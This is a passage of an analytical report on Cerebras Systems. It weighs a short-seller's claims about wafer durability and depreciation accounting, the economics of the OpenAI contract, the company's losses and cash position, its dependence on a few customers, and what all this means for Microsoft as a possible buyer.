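The mechanism is plausible. Repeated heating and cooling strains the connection between the wafer and its circuit board, and a wafer is far larger than an ordinary chip. Keeping it warm would reduce that strain. But dummy work alone doesn't prove that the hardware is fragile, because Nvidia's GB300 can also burn power deliberately when its work stops, to avoid sudden swings in its demand on the grid.

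Culper also disputes the origin of the flexible connector between the wafer and the board. In a 2018 interview, Feldman said Cerebras had invented a material for it and solved a 75-year-old problem, according to ServerNews' *Culper Research* (2026). Culper alleges that the material is another company's standard product. If so, that would damage Feldman's credibility, but it wouldn't mean the connector is less durable.

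The accounting allegation is easier to check against published figures. Culper says Cerebras assumed in its early draft filings that its data center machines would last 1.5 to 3 years, but assumed 3 to 5 years in its final listing documents. A company spreads a machine's cost over its assumed life, so doubling the life halves the annual charge and raises the reported margin.

Cerebras recorded $42.6 million of depreciation and amortization in the first half of 2026. If the change had halved that entire charge, the old assumption would have added another $42.6 million of costs and cut the core gross margin from 43 percent to about 33 percent. The true effect must be smaller, because some of the charge is for other assets. Cerebras may also have had a good reason for the change, such as evidence that its machines last longer than it first assumed.

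Cerebras does not appear to have published a detailed reply or any failure rates. Levi & Korsinsky's *CBRS SHAREHOLDER INVESTIGATION* (2026), a notice from another law firm seeking clients, quotes the company's most relevant statements, which predate Culper's report. In June, Feldman told analysts that Cerebras had "solved years ago" the problems of thermal expansion, power delivery and cooling. In August, he said it takes "millions of system hours" of hardening to reach the reliability that hyperscalers need. But a thousand machines accumulate more than 4 million hours in six months, so a fleet can reach that total before any machine has run for a year.

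No public, independent data shows how long the wafers last. Cerebras introduced the CS-3 in March 2024, and most CS-3s in service are much newer, so few can have reached the age at which Culper expects them to fail.

Warranty costs are also weak evidence about the failures Culper describes. Cerebras set aside $8.4 million for warranties in the first half of 2026, about 5 percent of hardware revenue, compared with 6 percent a year earlier. That shows no surge in early failures. But according to Levi & Korsinsky, Cerebras's 2024 draft filing described a warranty of only one to two years, so many of the failures Culper describes would happen after it had expired.

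If Culper is right, Cerebras could lose money on the OpenAI contract. At 30 kilowatts per machine, including cooling, OpenAI's 750 megawatts would power about 25,000 CS-3s, and the contract would bring in roughly $800,000 for each. The parts for each machine cost about $450,000, so building it and replacing it once would cost about $900,000 in parts, more than OpenAI pays, even before rent and electricity. Replacing only the wafer and its connector would cost less but still take much of the profit.

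Microsoft's exposure to wafer failures depends on whether it rents or buys the machines. If it rents, Cerebras has to replace failed wafers, and Microsoft suffers mainly from interruptions. If it buys, it bears the loss once the warranty ends. A customer of Microsoft's size could ask for private failure data and a longer warranty, and it would be careless not to after 28 October, though it may already have signed by then.

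### Losses and the cost of expansion

Cerebras lost $161.2 million in the third quarter of 2026 under GAAP, the standard American accounting rules. Its adjusted figure was a profit of $29.8 million, according to 证券时报, and some reports called this a net profit. Nearly all of the difference comes from two charges that 24/7 Wall St. lists: $155.1 million for paying employees in shares and $36.4 million for customer warrants. Neither uses cash, but both leave each existing share with a smaller part of the company.

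Even Cerebras's adjusted profit came from other income, not from selling computing. Wheatley gives an adjusted operating margin of minus 14 percent, which implies an adjusted operating loss of about $32 million. Cerebras must therefore have had about $62 million of other income, presumably interest on the money it raised when it listed its shares.

Cerebras's finances make a sudden collapse unlikely. At the end of June, the company had $8.6 billion in cash and short-term investments and could borrow another $850 million. Its operations had used only $47 million of cash in the previous six months. OpenAI also lent it $1 billion in January, according to The Energy Mag's *Cerebras Systems Reports Q1 2026 Revenue of $193.4 Million*.

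The expansion could still use up most of it. Filling 700 megawatts would take about 23,000 CS-3s or 13,000 CS-4 wafers. At $450,000 each, the parts would cost between $6 billion and $10 billion, though a CS-4 wafer probably costs more than $450,000. Rent would add about $1.9 billion a year at the rate Cerebras agreed to in Alabama, compared with a revenue target of about $2.85 billion for 2027. Cerebras passes some data center costs on to OpenAI, and other sites may be cheaper, but it still has to pay for empty space if its machines or customers arrive late. Dina reported in June that the shortage of space was already reducing Cerebras's margins.

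Wheatley reports that Cerebras is looking at ways to finance its growth. A firm commitment from Microsoft would help, since lenders would trust Microsoft to pay.

### Dependence on a few customers

Three customers provided 79 percent of Cerebras's third-quarter revenue. Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi accounted for 38 percent, OpenAI for 34 percent and G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, for 7 percent. MBZUAI's share was about $80 million, more than Cerebras's entire hardware revenue for the quarter, so the university must also be paying for cloud services.

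OpenAI accounted for about $72 million of Cerebras's quarterly revenue. At that rate, a $20 billion contract would take about 70 years to complete, so Cerebras will have to supply OpenAI much faster to deliver on time. Feldman expects OpenAI's share of revenue to fall gradually, according to 杨 in *Cerebras电话会：“快速推理需求是无限的”，明年一季度上线AWS Bedrock*. That share will probably rise first, unless sales to AWS, Oracle and Microsoft grow very quickly.

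Cerebras's need for other large customers should have helped Microsoft in the negotiations. Microsoft could have asked for a low price, a share warrant or a guaranteed place at a particular site, though there is no public evidence that it got any of these.

OpenAI matters much more to Cerebras than Microsoft does, which is a risk for Microsoft. While OpenAI wants more capacity, Cerebras will be tempted to serve it first and assign its engineers to OpenAI's models. If OpenAI cut back, Microsoft could have as much capacity as it wanted, but its supplier would have years of rent to pay and far less income. Owning the machines would let Microsoft keep them running for a while if Cerebras got into trouble, but Microsoft would still depend on Cerebras to repair the wafers and adapt new models to them.
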